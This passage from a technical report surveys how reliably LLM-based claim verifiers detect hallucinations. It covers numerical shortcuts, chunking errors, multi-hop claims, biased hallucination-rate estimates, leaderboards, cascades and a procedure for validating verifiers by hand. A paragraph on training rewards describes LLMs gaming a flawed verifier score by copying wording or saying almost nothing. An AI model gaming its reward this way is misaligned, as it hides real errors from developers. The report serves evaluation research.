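The clearest case of shortcut learning comes from claims with numbers. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) took true claims from QuanTemp, a dataset of real numerical claims with evidence, and altered each number to make the claim false, leaving the evidence unchanged. In one example, US unemployment is 3.5% in the evidence and "six percent" in the altered claim.

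The table shows accuracy (%). A verifier should accept the original claims in the first row and reject the altered claims in the others.

| Claim | Qwen3-8B, untrained | Qwen3-8B, trained on original claims | Qwen3-8B, trained on original and altered claims | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.4 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 78.1 |
| Wrong number in different form ("six percent") | 69.6 | 7.4 | 96.3 | 86.1 |
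| "About" a wrong number | 85.1 | 8.6 | 95.7 | 92.7 |
| Wrong range | 82.4 | 9.5 | 95.8 | 93.4 |
| Random number | 87.0 | 12.5 | 99.5 | 90.1 |
| Negated value | 27.3 | 7.7 | 98.1 | 39.2 |
| Number hidden behind # signs | 8.9 | 5.6 | 100.0 | 17.0 |

After training on the original claims alone, Qwen3-8B accepted 96% of the true claims and 91% of the false copies, so changing the number barely affected its verdict. Before this training, it rejected 87% of claims with a random number, so it was able to compare numbers. True and false claims in the original training data presumably differ in other ways that are easier to learn, so the model learned those and stopped checking the figures. An ordinary test set with the same patterns would have shown only an improvement.

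Adding altered claims to the training data fixed the fault, but only for changes similar to those in training. When Aarnes and Setty left out claims altered with random numbers, ranges or "about" from training, the model still caught at least 94% of them. It caught 62% of claims with numbers in a different form when training included no examples of them, and 13% of claims with hidden numbers when those were left out.

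GPT-5.4 Pro averaged 74% on the altered claims, compared with 98% for the trained 8-billion-parameter model. Most of GPT-5.4 Pro's errors came from negated and hidden numbers, and it caught 86% to 93% of the other kinds of alteration. The comparison is a little unfair because Aarnes and Setty count a claim with a hidden number as false, while a verifier could reasonably label what remains of the claim as supported. Training on such examples mostly teaches the model this labelling rule.

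Numbers were also harder to check than other details in a test on financial text. The detector in *FinGround* (2026) had an F1 of 88.1% on numerical claims and 95.6% on claims about the attributes of a company or other entity. The evidence on dates is mixed. Mamta and Cocarascu conclude that the models they tested do worse on claims that mention dates or times. Llama 3 8B with solved examples scored 57.5% on such claims and 68.7% on the rest, but Gemma 7B did slightly better on claims with dates or times in two of three settings.

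There is less evidence on other languages. Aarnes and Setty tested their trained model on Spanish claims without training it on Spanish data. Its accuracy was 97.5%, but the untrained model already reached 96.4%, which leaves little room to measure transfer. In their English test set, about 90% of the altered claims are false, so a model that always answered "false" would score about 90%. The same may be true of the Spanish set.

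### Documents that contradict what the model remembers

Another shortcut is for an LLM to judge a claim by its own knowledge instead of the document. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with ConflictBank, which pairs true statements from Wikipedia with false versions and documents rewritten to agree with them. A verifier given a rewritten document should accept the false statement and reject the true one.

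GPT-4o-mini scored the unsupported statement above the supported one in 3.1% of cases when the document was false, and in 0.2% when it was true. The gap between the two scores was also narrower when the document was false, so a claim could fall on the wrong side of a threshold even if the supported statement still scored higher. Users should be especially careful with fiction, disputed subjects and facts that have changed since the LLM's training.

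### Evidence spread over a long document

A verifier that accepts a claim only if a single chunk supports it will go wrong when the evidence is spread over several chunks. Suppose the claim is that the founder of a company was born in Oslo. One chunk names the founder as Eva Lind, and another, ten pages later, mentions that Lind was born in Oslo. The whole document supports the claim, but neither chunk does, so

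M(D, c) = max {0, 0} = 0.

Godbole and Jia measured the effect by running Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on whole documents and then on the same documents in 500-token chunks. Only the chunking changed, so it must have caused the difference in results. The table gives results (%) for documents longer than 500 words. Godbole and Jia divide RAGTruth into four datasets by source, and the last row is the mean over all twelve datasets with documents this long.

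| Dataset | TPR, whole | TPR, chunks | TNR, whole | TNR, chunks | Balanced accuracy, whole | Balanced accuracy, chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | 84.4 | 63.3 | 86.5 | 90.6 | 85.5 | 76.9 |
| RAGTruth restaurant records | 80.9 | 71.5 | 82.7 | 85.9 | 81.8 | 78.7 |
| TofuEval-MeetB | 90.6 | 82.0 | 63.7 | 69.6 | 77.1 | 75.8 |
| ClaimVerify | 90.3 | 89.9 | 58.8 | 59.3 | 74.6 | 74.6 |
| AggreFact-CNN | 92.3 | 83.0 | 24.4 | 37.8 | 58.4 | 60.4 |
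| Mean of twelve datasets | 86.5 | 79.3 | 64.3 | 69.0 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

With chunking, the verifier accepted fewer supported claims on all twelve datasets, which lowered the TPR. It also accepted fewer unsupported claims on eleven datasets, which raised the TNR, and the TNR stayed the same on the other, even though each chunk gave the verifier another chance to accept an unsupported claim by mistake. Accepting fewer claims helped on AggreFact-CNN, where the verifier had been accepting far too many.

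Chunking lowered the average balanced accuracy by only 1.2 points, and more than half of the total loss came from WiCE, probably because Wikipedia's editors often combine details from different parts of a source. A developer who looked only at the average might miss that, with chunking, the verifier rejects over a third of the supported claims in a collection like WiCE.

Godbole and Jia also found a way to predict which claims chunking will affect. They take the share of a claim's word pairs found in the whole document and subtract the highest share found in any single chunk:

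R2-diff = overlap(D, c) − max { overlap(D₁, c), …, overlap(Dₖ, c) }.

If R2-diff is above zero, the claim shares words with more than one part of the document. For such claims, chunking changed the verdict from supported to unsupported more than 10% of the time on eight of the eleven datasets plotted. The opposite change always happened less than 5% of the time. R2-diff needs no labels, so a user can calculate it on new text before choosing a verifier.

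A verifier that reads the whole document at once avoids this problem. Where that isn't possible, giving the verifier more text at a time may help. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, most methods improved when given more retrieved context, though the benefit varied by subject.

### Claims that need several steps

A verifier can have all the evidence and still misjudge a claim if it can't combine the pieces. Seo and colleagues tested this ability using Hover, whose claims draw on multiple articles, and CoverBench, which includes tables and JSON records. The table shows macro F1 (%) on ClearFacts, their cleaned benchmark, where guessing would score about 50%. The two larger LLMs had solved examples in their prompts.

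| Verifier | LLM-AggreFact | SciFact | CoverBench | Hover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 85.4 | 93.2 | 75.1 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 93.2 | 71.3 | 79.0 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 82.0 | 89.8 | 59.3 | 74.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on ANLI | 80.8 | 86.5 | 58.5 | 75.6 |
| ClearCheck | 81.1 | 87.5 | 66.0 | 81.0 |

MiniCheck-7B was within about three points of o1 on LLM-AggreFact and SciFact, but 16 points behind on CoverBench and 10 behind on Hover. A user who knew only its LLM-AggreFact score would have no reason to expect these larger gaps. The paper's appendix gives somewhat different figures, but the gaps are still large, with MiniCheck-7B scoring 60.0% on CoverBench and 76.8% on Hover, compared with 78.5% and 87.9% for o1.

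This looks more like a missing ability than a shortcut, because MiniCheck-7B's training gave it little practice at combining sources. To supply that practice, Seo and colleagues built training data with a procedure they call extract-ask-answer:

1. An LLM extracts a fact from a Wikipedia article. From the article on computers, it might take "Computers can execute programs."
2. It asks a question about that fact, such as "What is a computer program?"
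3. It retrieves another article and answers the question from it. The answer here is that a program is a set of instructions for a computer to execute.
4. After several rounds, it writes a claim that combines the facts. The articles that supplied them together serve as the grounding document.
5. To make an unsupported claim, the researchers remove some of the articles or change a detail in the claim.

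ClearCheck is Llama 3.1 8B trained on 25,200 of these examples and 57,000 from ANLI. It scored 7.5 points higher on CoverBench and 5.4 higher on Hover than the same model trained only on ANLI, which closed about half of the gap to o1. It also scored 0.3 points higher on LLM-AggreFact and 1.0 higher on SciFact, so adding the new examples didn't weaken the model's existing skills.

The gain on CoverBench is better evidence of a general skill than the gain on Hover. Hover's claims come from linked Wikipedia articles, much like the new training data, while CoverBench includes tables and records that look quite different from Wikipedia prose.

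ClearCheck, which was trained on both direct answers and written-out reasoning, scored 83.8% on the whole benchmark. A version trained on the same claims but only with direct answers scored 80.9%, no better than the model trained on ANLI alone. Training on the reasoning seems to have been essential to the improvement, even though ClearCheck does equally well whether or not it writes its reasoning out.

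ClearCheck shows that developers can partly fix a weakness once they know about it. Seo and colleagues knew what to train for because two labelled benchmarks had revealed the weakness, but someone who applies a verifier to a new kind of document may have no such benchmark.

Verifiers can struggle with a document's format even when the claim is simple. In Godbole and Jia's results, MiniCheck-FT5 rejected 51% of the supported claims about RAGTruth's restaurant records, compared with 12% for summaries of CNN articles in the same benchmark. GPT-4 Turbo rejected only 7% of the supported claims about the restaurant records. Splitting the records into chunks explains some of MiniCheck-FT5's difficulty, but chunking raised Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's rejection rate on them by only about nine percentage points. MiniCheck-FT5's training documents were all ordinary prose, which probably explains much of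 the rest.

### Answers with several errors

A verifier may detect that an answer is wrong without measuring how wrong it is. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) tested this using correct answers to 100 questions. For each answer, an LLM wrote a faithful paraphrase and four versions with more and more errors. In one set, the mildest corrupted version moves the US Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5, and the worst also changes the year and states that the colonies broke away from Spain. The scoring methods compared each version with the correct answer, which served as the grounding document.

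The researchers used Kendall's tau to measure whether scores fell as errors increased. A tau of −1 means that they always did. LLMs that judged a whole answer at once had a tau between −0.70 and −0.86. Methods that split the answer into claims and checked each one had a tau between −0.94 and −0.96. With Llama 3.3 70B, tau was −0.86 when it judged whole answers and −0.94 when it only split them into claims and a small NLI model checked the claims. This suggests that the method mattered as well as the choice of LLM. The judges were open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, so a frontier LLM might do better.

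One splitting method, which used GPT-4o-mini, gave scores that fell steadily from 1 for the paraphrases to about 0.2 for the worst versions, in which about 20% of the facts were still correct. Splitting therefore seems more useful for measuring how much of an answer is wrong than for LLM-AggreFact, where a verifier only has to decide whether a claim contains any error.

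## Can verifiers be relied on to measure and filter model output?

Verifiers can detect large differences between language models and remove many unsupported claims. But the hallucination rates they give are often wrong by more than the differences people want to measure. Users can detect this error and partly correct it by hand-labelling claims from their own texts.

### Similar scores, different flags

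Two verifiers with nearly the same average score can flag quite different claims. Godbole and Jia tested five verifiers on the 14 datasets of LLM-AggreFact, counting RAGTruth as four. The two best, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and GPT-4 Turbo, averaged 77.4% and 76.2% balanced accuracy. The researchers took every claim that at least one of the two had flagged as unsupported and calculated the share that both had flagged. For example, if each verifier flags 100 claims and 60 are the same, the share is 60 / 140 = 43%. The actual share was below 50% on five of the 14 datasets and below 65% on nine.

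The two verifiers' flags overlapped less on the datasets where fewer than a quarter of the claims are unsupported. Many flags on these datasets are false, and the two verifiers probably flag different supported claims.

On ExpertQA, GPT-4 Turbo accepts 68% of supported claims and catches 53% of unsupported ones. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B accepts 53% and catches 67%, so both have a balanced accuracy of about 60%. A developer who relies on one verifier's flags to learn what an LLM gets wrong may therefore see a skewed sample of the LLM's errors.

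### Errors in estimated hallucination rates

The simplest way to estimate an LLM's hallucination rate is to run a verifier on its claims and take the share it flags. The table compares such estimates with the human labels in Godbole and Jia's study. All figures are percentages of claims.

| Dataset and LLM | Human labels | GPT-4 Turbo | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | MiniCheck-RBTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
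| TofuEval-MediaS, "Model-Extra" | 19.2 | 6.3 | 15.7 | 31.4 |
| LFQA, GPT-3 | 78.9 | 62.7 | 69.1 | 81.1 |
| RAGTruth search answers (MARCO), Llama-2-70B | 3.6 | 21.0 | 26.2 | 32.3 |
| RAGTruth restaurant records (Yelp), GPT-4 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 9.9 | 31.9 |
| ExpertQA, GPT-4 with evidence found afterwards | 22.1 | 52.8 | 74.8 | 86.3 |

The estimates are too high in some rows and too low in others. The ExpertQA labels are disputed, so part of the error in that row may come from the annotators.

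Much of the pattern follows from the verifier's two error rates. If u is the true share of unsupported claims, the share that the verifier flags is

q = u × TNR + (1 − u) × (1 − TPR).

A verifier's estimate of the share of unsupported claims is too high when false flags outnumber missed unsupported claims, and too low when the reverse is true. For example, a verifier might pass 90% of supported claims (its TPR) and flag 70% of unsupported ones (its TNR). If 5% of an LLM's claims are unsupported, this verifier flags 13% of them all. If 25% are unsupported, the two kinds of error cancel and it flags exactly 25%. If 60% are unsupported, it flags only 46%. The verifier can therefore make the difference between an accurate LLM and an inaccurate one look smaller than it is.

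Errors in the estimated rate are larger for whole responses than for single claims, because one flagged claim is enough to flag a response. For "Model-Extra" in the table, GPT-4 Turbo's estimate was 12.9 points too low for claims (6.3% instead of 19.2%) and 29.8 points too low for summaries (19.2% instead of 49.0%). If every summary had three sentences with independent errors, the true rate for summaries would be 1 − (1 − 0.192)³ = 47% and the estimate 1 − (1 − 0.063)³ = 18%, both close to the actual figures.

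High agreement with people doesn't guarantee an accurate hallucination rate either. *EJAI* (2026), which studied an AI system for discussing the environmental effects of data centres, used two LLMs to check the system's claims against its evidence. On a sample of 185 claims, GPT-4o agreed with the human labels 90.0% of the time, slightly more often than the humans agreed with each other (88.6%). But it flagged 3.8% of the claims, while 9.5% of the human labels were flags. GPT-6 Astra flagged 13.5% of the claims. The researchers reported both LLMs' results.

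### Can verifiers rank language models?

If a verifier had the same TPR and TNR for every LLM, its estimates would shrink the differences between LLMs but keep their order, apart from sampling error.

A verifier's error rates vary with the LLM whose claims it checks. On the MARCO questions, annotators found 3.6% of Llama-2-70B's claims unsupported and 8.4% of Mistral-7B's. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B flagged 26.2% of Llama's claims and 23.9% of Mistral's, which reverses the order. It must have rejected many more of Llama's supported claims.

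Godbole and Jia tested rankings by looking at pairs of LLMs. For each pair, they asked whether the two hallucination rates differ significantly under a two-proportion z-test:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)].

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of claims, and p is the rate for all the claims combined. A difference is significant at the 5% level if |z| is above 1.96. The researchers ran the test once with the human labels and once with the verifier's verdicts, and counted the verifier as wrong if the conclusions differed. Suppose two LLMs wrote 400 claims each, with true rates of 12% and 18%. Then |z| is 2.4, so the difference is significant. If the verifier's rates are 14% and 18%, |z| is only 1.5, so the test with its verdicts doesn't detect the difference.

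Across eight datasets, GPT-4 Turbo was wrong on 26% of pairs on average. The paper gives 20% for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, but the results it published for the eight datasets average about 23%. A count of the pairs in those results shows that GPT-4 Turbo found 37 of the 47 significant differences, and also found a difference in 14 of the 46 pairs where the human labels showed none. Neither verifier reversed a significant difference.

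This test is somewhat harsh. Two similar LLMs can fall on opposite sides of the 5% cut-off by chance, so a second set of human labels would probably produce some "errors" too.

Balanced accuracy is a poor guide to how well a verifier ranks LLMs. On six datasets with six LLMs each, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.67 with the human rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement and each pair of LLMs ranked in the opposite order lowers tau by 0.13. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 0.80, despite a balanced accuracy about four points lower. The averages are noisy with so few LLMs, but they give no reason to use leaderboard position to choose a verifier for ranking LLMs.

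### Correcting an estimated rate

If the user knows the verifier's TPR and TNR, the formula for the flagged share can be solved for the true rate:

u = [q − (1 − TPR)] / [TPR + TNR − 1].

Statisticians call this the adjusted count. Godbole and Jia write it as (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), where FPR is the false-positive rate. They treat "unsupported" as the positive class, so their TPR is this report's TNR, and their FPR is 1 minus this report's TPR. They also set results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1.

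Suppose hand-labelled claims show a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 70%, and the verifier flags 19% of a new LLM's claims. The corrected rate is

u = (0.19 − 0.10) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.09 / 0.60 = 15%.

Dividing by TPR + TNR − 1 also enlarges any sampling error in the flagged share, here by a factor of 1.7. For a weak verifier, this divisor is close to zero, so the correction is useless.

The correction also fails when the labelled data contain few unsupported claims, because the measured TNR is then little more than a guess. Suppose only two of 250 labelled claims are unsupported. If the verifier happens to catch both, its measured TNR is 100% and the corrected rate is 10%. If it catches one, the corrected rate is 22.5%. If it catches neither, the formula gives a negative number, which is set to 0%.

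Using RAGTruth's CNN summaries, Godbole and Jia measured Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's error rates on one LLM's summaries and used them to correct the hallucination rates of the other five LLMs. With GPT-3.5's summaries, where 0.8% of claims are unsupported, the correction raised the average error from 4.5 to 65.6 points. With Llama-2-13B's summaries, where 9.6% are unsupported, it lowered the average error from 3.5 to 1.8 points. They advise against measuring the verifier's error rates on the LLM with the lowest hallucination rate.

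The correction needs data with enough unsupported claims, and the verifier must also have the same error rates for the new LLM as for the LLM that supplied the data. On the restaurant records, 21.7% of Mistral-7B's claims are unsupported, but correcting with its data still made the estimates slightly worse.

Another method is to adjust the threshold until the verifier flags the right share of one LLM's labelled claims, then use that threshold for the other LLMs. Godbole and Jia calibrated on each of six LLMs in turn and estimated the rates of the other five. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

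| RAGTruth source | No correction | Adjusted count | Threshold tuned for the right rate | Threshold tuned for balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN articles | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Search answers (MARCO) | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Restaurant records (Yelp) | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

Tuning for the right rate reduced the error on all four sources, most of all on MARCO, where it fell from 14.4 to 3.4 points. Tuning for balanced accuracy made every estimate worse. When unsupported claims are rare, it often catches a few more of them but adds many false flags.

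The tuned threshold gives the right rate because false flags and misses cancel out, which can happen even if many individual verdicts are wrong. At the extreme, a program that flagged 7% of claims at random would give the right rate for an LLM with a 7% hallucination rate, but it would give every other LLM 7% too. So a user who tunes the threshold this way should check that the verifier still gives higher rates to LLMs that hallucinate more.

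### Leaderboards and training rewards

Vectara, a company that sells software for retrieval-augmented generation, runs a public leaderboard of hallucination rates. Each LLM summarises the same unpublished set of articles, which number more than 7,700 according to DEV.co's *Hallucination leaderboard*. The company's own verifier, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Keeping the articles private stops developers from training on them, but it also prevents outsiders from measuring HHEM's errors on them.

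*GauntletScore* reports that on 22 October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%. The newer models may add more unsupported material to their summaries. They may also paraphrase more, which would raise their rates because verifiers tend to reject supported claims that share few words with the document. Without human labels for the same summaries, we can't tell which explanation is right.

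Evidence on HHEM's accuracy is mixed. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* announcement reports that it beat GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 at detecting hallucinations, but this was the company's own test against models that are now old. On FaithBench, a deliberately difficult set of summaries by ten LLMs, an open version of HHEM 2.1 was only 53% accurate. In response to the limitations of existing detectors, Tamber, Bao and colleagues, some of them at Vectara, describe a second leaderboard in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025). Its judge, FaithJudge, is an LLM prompted with human-labelled examples for the same source text. This should make it more accurate, but people must label examples for every source text.

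FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark that tests whether long responses stick to a supplied document, uses three LLMs as judges because a single judge might favour its own output. Tamber and colleagues found little sign of such favouritism among their own three judges. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked itself second, while the other two ranked it first. A majority vote of the three was often more accurate than one judge, though not on RAGTruth's question-answering set. They kept a single judge to save money. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a comparison of commercial retrieval systems, did find a bias towards models from the judge's own family, and a panel of judges from several families corrected it.

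*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version of FACTS Grounding with improved judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% and GPT-5 69.6%, each with a margin of about two points. Such margins reflect how many responses the judges scored and don't account for mistakes that the judges make consistently. Compared with human annotations, the automated judge for the suite's separate image benchmark caught 78% of the contradictions, and 63% of its flags were correct. A judge that its developers consider good enough for a leaderboard can therefore still make many errors.

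The two leaderboards rank some models differently. GPT-4.1 has a lower hallucination rate than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Vectara's leaderboard (5.6% against 7.0%), but it scores far lower on FACTS Grounding (45.6% against 74.2%). These results could both be right, because the leaderboards use different tasks as well as different judges. A hallucination rate describes an LLM on a particular task, as measured by a particular verifier, and may not hold for other tasks or verifiers.

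Developers can also use a verifier's score as a reward when they train an LLM. Coman (2025) points out that a reward for retrieval-based answers must cover not only faithfulness but also completeness, relevance and whether a refusal was appropriate. Otherwise an LLM could earn a high reward by saying almost nothing. A verifier's flaws also matter more in training than in measurement, because the LLM is rewarded for anything that raises the score. If the verifier favours copied wording, the LLM will probably learn to copy. The error rates the developer measured before training may then no longer apply.

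### Using a verifier as a filter

Many systems use a verifier to block unsupported answers before a user sees them. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes this as the mainstream design and warns that a verifier with a 95% catch rate lets through one in every twenty unsupported answers. The verifiers in recent tests catch less than 95% of unsupported answers.

In Do Rosario and Atef's test, Jev and GPT-6 Astra had almost the same balanced accuracy, but Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims and Astra accepted 14.1%. The next table applies their error rates to a hypothetical batch of 1,000 claims, 100 of them unsupported.

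| | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims that pass | 23 | 14 |
| Supported claims that the filter removes | 164 | 239 |
| Unsupported share of what passes | 3.0% | 2.1% |

Either filter would remove most of the unsupported claims, but also about a fifth or a quarter of the supported ones. Jev is better suited to applications where it is important to keep supported claims, and Astra to those where a false statement could do harm.

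A filter can also leave its uncertain cases to a person or another model. When Do Rosario and Atef counted only the claims on which Jev was most confident, it accepted 2.1% of the unsupported ones, and 97% of the claims it accepted were supported. But these high-confidence claims were only 35% of the total, so the rest would have to be checked another way.

### Do combined systems do better?

Do Rosario and Atef simulated a cascade in which Astra decides only the claims that Jev, the cheaper model, is unsure about. Jev gives a probability p that a claim is supported, and its verdict stands if the larger of p and 1 − p reaches a threshold.

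| System | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims accepted | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| Cascade (30% passed to Astra) | 74.1% | 19.2% | $2.92 |
| Random 31% passed to Astra | 73.4% | – | $2.81 |
| Astra alone | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |

The cascade was about as accurate as Astra at a third of the cost, but it accepted more unsupported claims. It cost 61 times as much as Jev alone and scored 0.8 points higher (95% interval −3.4 to +4.9). The sample is too small to show that choosing claims by confidence works better than choosing them at random.

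In principle a cascade could do much better, since passing on exactly the claims that Jev got wrong would have raised balanced accuracy to 82.9%. But Jev's confidence only moderately predicts its mistakes. The area under the ROC curve was 0.87 for separating supported from unsupported claims, but 0.72 for separating Jev's correct verdicts from its wrong ones. Both researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells claim verification, though they released their predictions and code.

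A cascade did better on a different kind of task, general evaluation. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, fixed the confidence threshold in advance and tested it on 1,610 new pairs. The cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. Jev fell behind on tasks where the judge has to work out the answer, such as mathematics and code, and its confidence was lower there. A verifier's confidence may drop less when a well-written summary contains a subtle error. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that few studies have tested whether the confidence of decision models is reliable across different types of hallucination.

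RAIM, a system by Onofri and Di Pietro, combines many small judges instead. *GauntletScore* describes how it feeds the outputs of ten open-weight LLMs, each with 4 to 9 billion parameters, into a logistic regression that learns from labelled claims how much weight to give each judge. The researchers test it on claims it wasn't trained on. RAIM also uses the judges' outputs to predict whether the panel will beat its best member. On eight benchmarks, it scored about 2.9 points of balanced accuracy below a frontier LLM, at about 1/64 of the price. Because the weights come from labelled claims, a user with a new kind of text may have to label some claims from it and refit the weights.

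Adding judges helps less than one might expect, because LLMs tend to make the same mistakes. If every pair of judges has errors with correlation ρ, a standard formula for the number of independent votes that n judges are worth is

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

If the correlation between judges is ρ = 0.4, nine judges are worth about 2.1 independent votes, and adding more judges could never raise this above 2.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found values in this range for a panel of nine LLMs on entailment tasks. The panel scored 72.0% on one dataset, where its best member scored 71.8%, and 77.7% on another, where its best member scored 84.2%. Weighting the judges by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap to what independent judges would achieve. The exact number of effective votes depends on the panel, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives this caveat for its own estimates.

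A panel can still change the balance between rejecting supported claims and accepting unsupported ones. With its two-reader rule for contradictions, GauntletScore accepted 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims than its frontier reader did alone, but caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones.

### Is an imperfect verifier worth using?

The strongest argument for verifiers is their cost. Jev checks a thousand claims for about five cents, while Niwa and colleagues spent about $7.50 per claim on human labels. A developer who changes a prompt every day can't wait for annotators after each change.

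Verifiers also rank LLMs well when the true differences are large. In LFQA, hallucination rates run from 7.4% for WebGPT to 78.9% for GPT-3, and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's scores led to the same conclusion as the human labels for all 15 pairs of LLMs. No labelling should be needed to safely drop a model that performs as badly as GPT-3 did there.

People can also review the flagged claims and discard the false flags, which may be the majority when the text has few errors. But reviewers don't see the unsupported claims that the verifier accepted, so they can't tell from the flags how many errors remain.

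Caution matters most when publishing a hallucination rate or claiming a small improvement. In the results above, verifiers misjudged rates by 10 or 20 points, and the size and direction of the error changed with the dataset and the LLM. A method that lowers the measured rate from 12% to 9% might have made the LLM more accurate, or only made it copy more from its sources. Godbole and Jia therefore recommend that anyone who claims one LLM hallucinates less than another also check the verifier by hand on claims from both. In systems that search for evidence, the verifier may also flag a claim only because the search failed.

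### How to validate a verifier on local texts

The following procedure builds on the advice of Godbole and Jia and standard sampling theory.

1. **Write down what counts as support.** Annotators need rules for common knowledge, rounding and likely inferences, and they should read exactly the text that the verifier receives. Two people should label at least part of the sample independently, to show how often the rules leave room for disagreement.

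2. **Sample real output.** The claims should come from every LLM that the user wants to compare, preferably in answer to the same inputs. The random sample should be large enough to include heavily copied claims, heavily reworded ones and, if the verifier splits documents into chunks, claims that draw on distant passages. If such claims are rare, the user can label extra ones and report them separately.

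3. **Label enough unsupported claims.** For a margin of error m at 95% confidence, the number needed is about TNR × (1 − TNR) × (1.96 / m)². The table assumes a TNR of 75%.

| Margin of error on the TNR | Unsupported claims needed | Claims to label if 20% are unsupported | Claims to label if 5% are unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 72 | 360 | 1,440 |
| ±5 points | 288 | 1,440 | 5,760 |
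| ±3 points | 800 | 4,000 | 16,000 |

Seo and colleagues' readers needed four minutes per example, so checking 1,440 claims at that rate would take 96 hours. The number of claims needed is somewhat higher in practice, because claims from the same response often share their errors.

4. **If unsupported claims are rare, sample by verdict.** Suppose a verifier flags 1,000 of 10,000 claims. The user labels 200 of the flagged claims and finds 80 unsupported, which implies 400 among all the flagged ones. The user also labels 300 of the accepted claims and finds 6 unsupported, which implies 180 among the 9,000 accepted. The hallucination rate is then about 580 / 10,000 = 5.8%, and the TNR is 400 / 580 = 69%. This finds 86 unsupported claims with 500 labels, where a simple random sample would find about 29. But the six misses carry great weight. Their sampling error alone means the TNR could be anywhere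 from about 55% to 92%, so any further labels should go to accepted claims.

5. **Set the threshold on one part of the labels and test it on the rest.** A user who wants an accurate rate should tune for that. A user who wants a filter should decide how many unsupported claims may pass and choose the threshold that achieves it.

6. **Report the error rates separately.** A useful report gives the TPR and TNR for each LLM with their margins of error, the number of labelled claims of each kind, and the share of flags that are correct. It gives the hallucination rate both before and after correction, and states whether the rate refers to claims or whole responses.

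7. **Repeat the check after a change.** A new LLM, prompt or type of document can change the error rates, and so can an update to the verifier. Do Rosario and Atef specified an exact version of Jev in every request, because the default name can start pointing to a newer model without notice.
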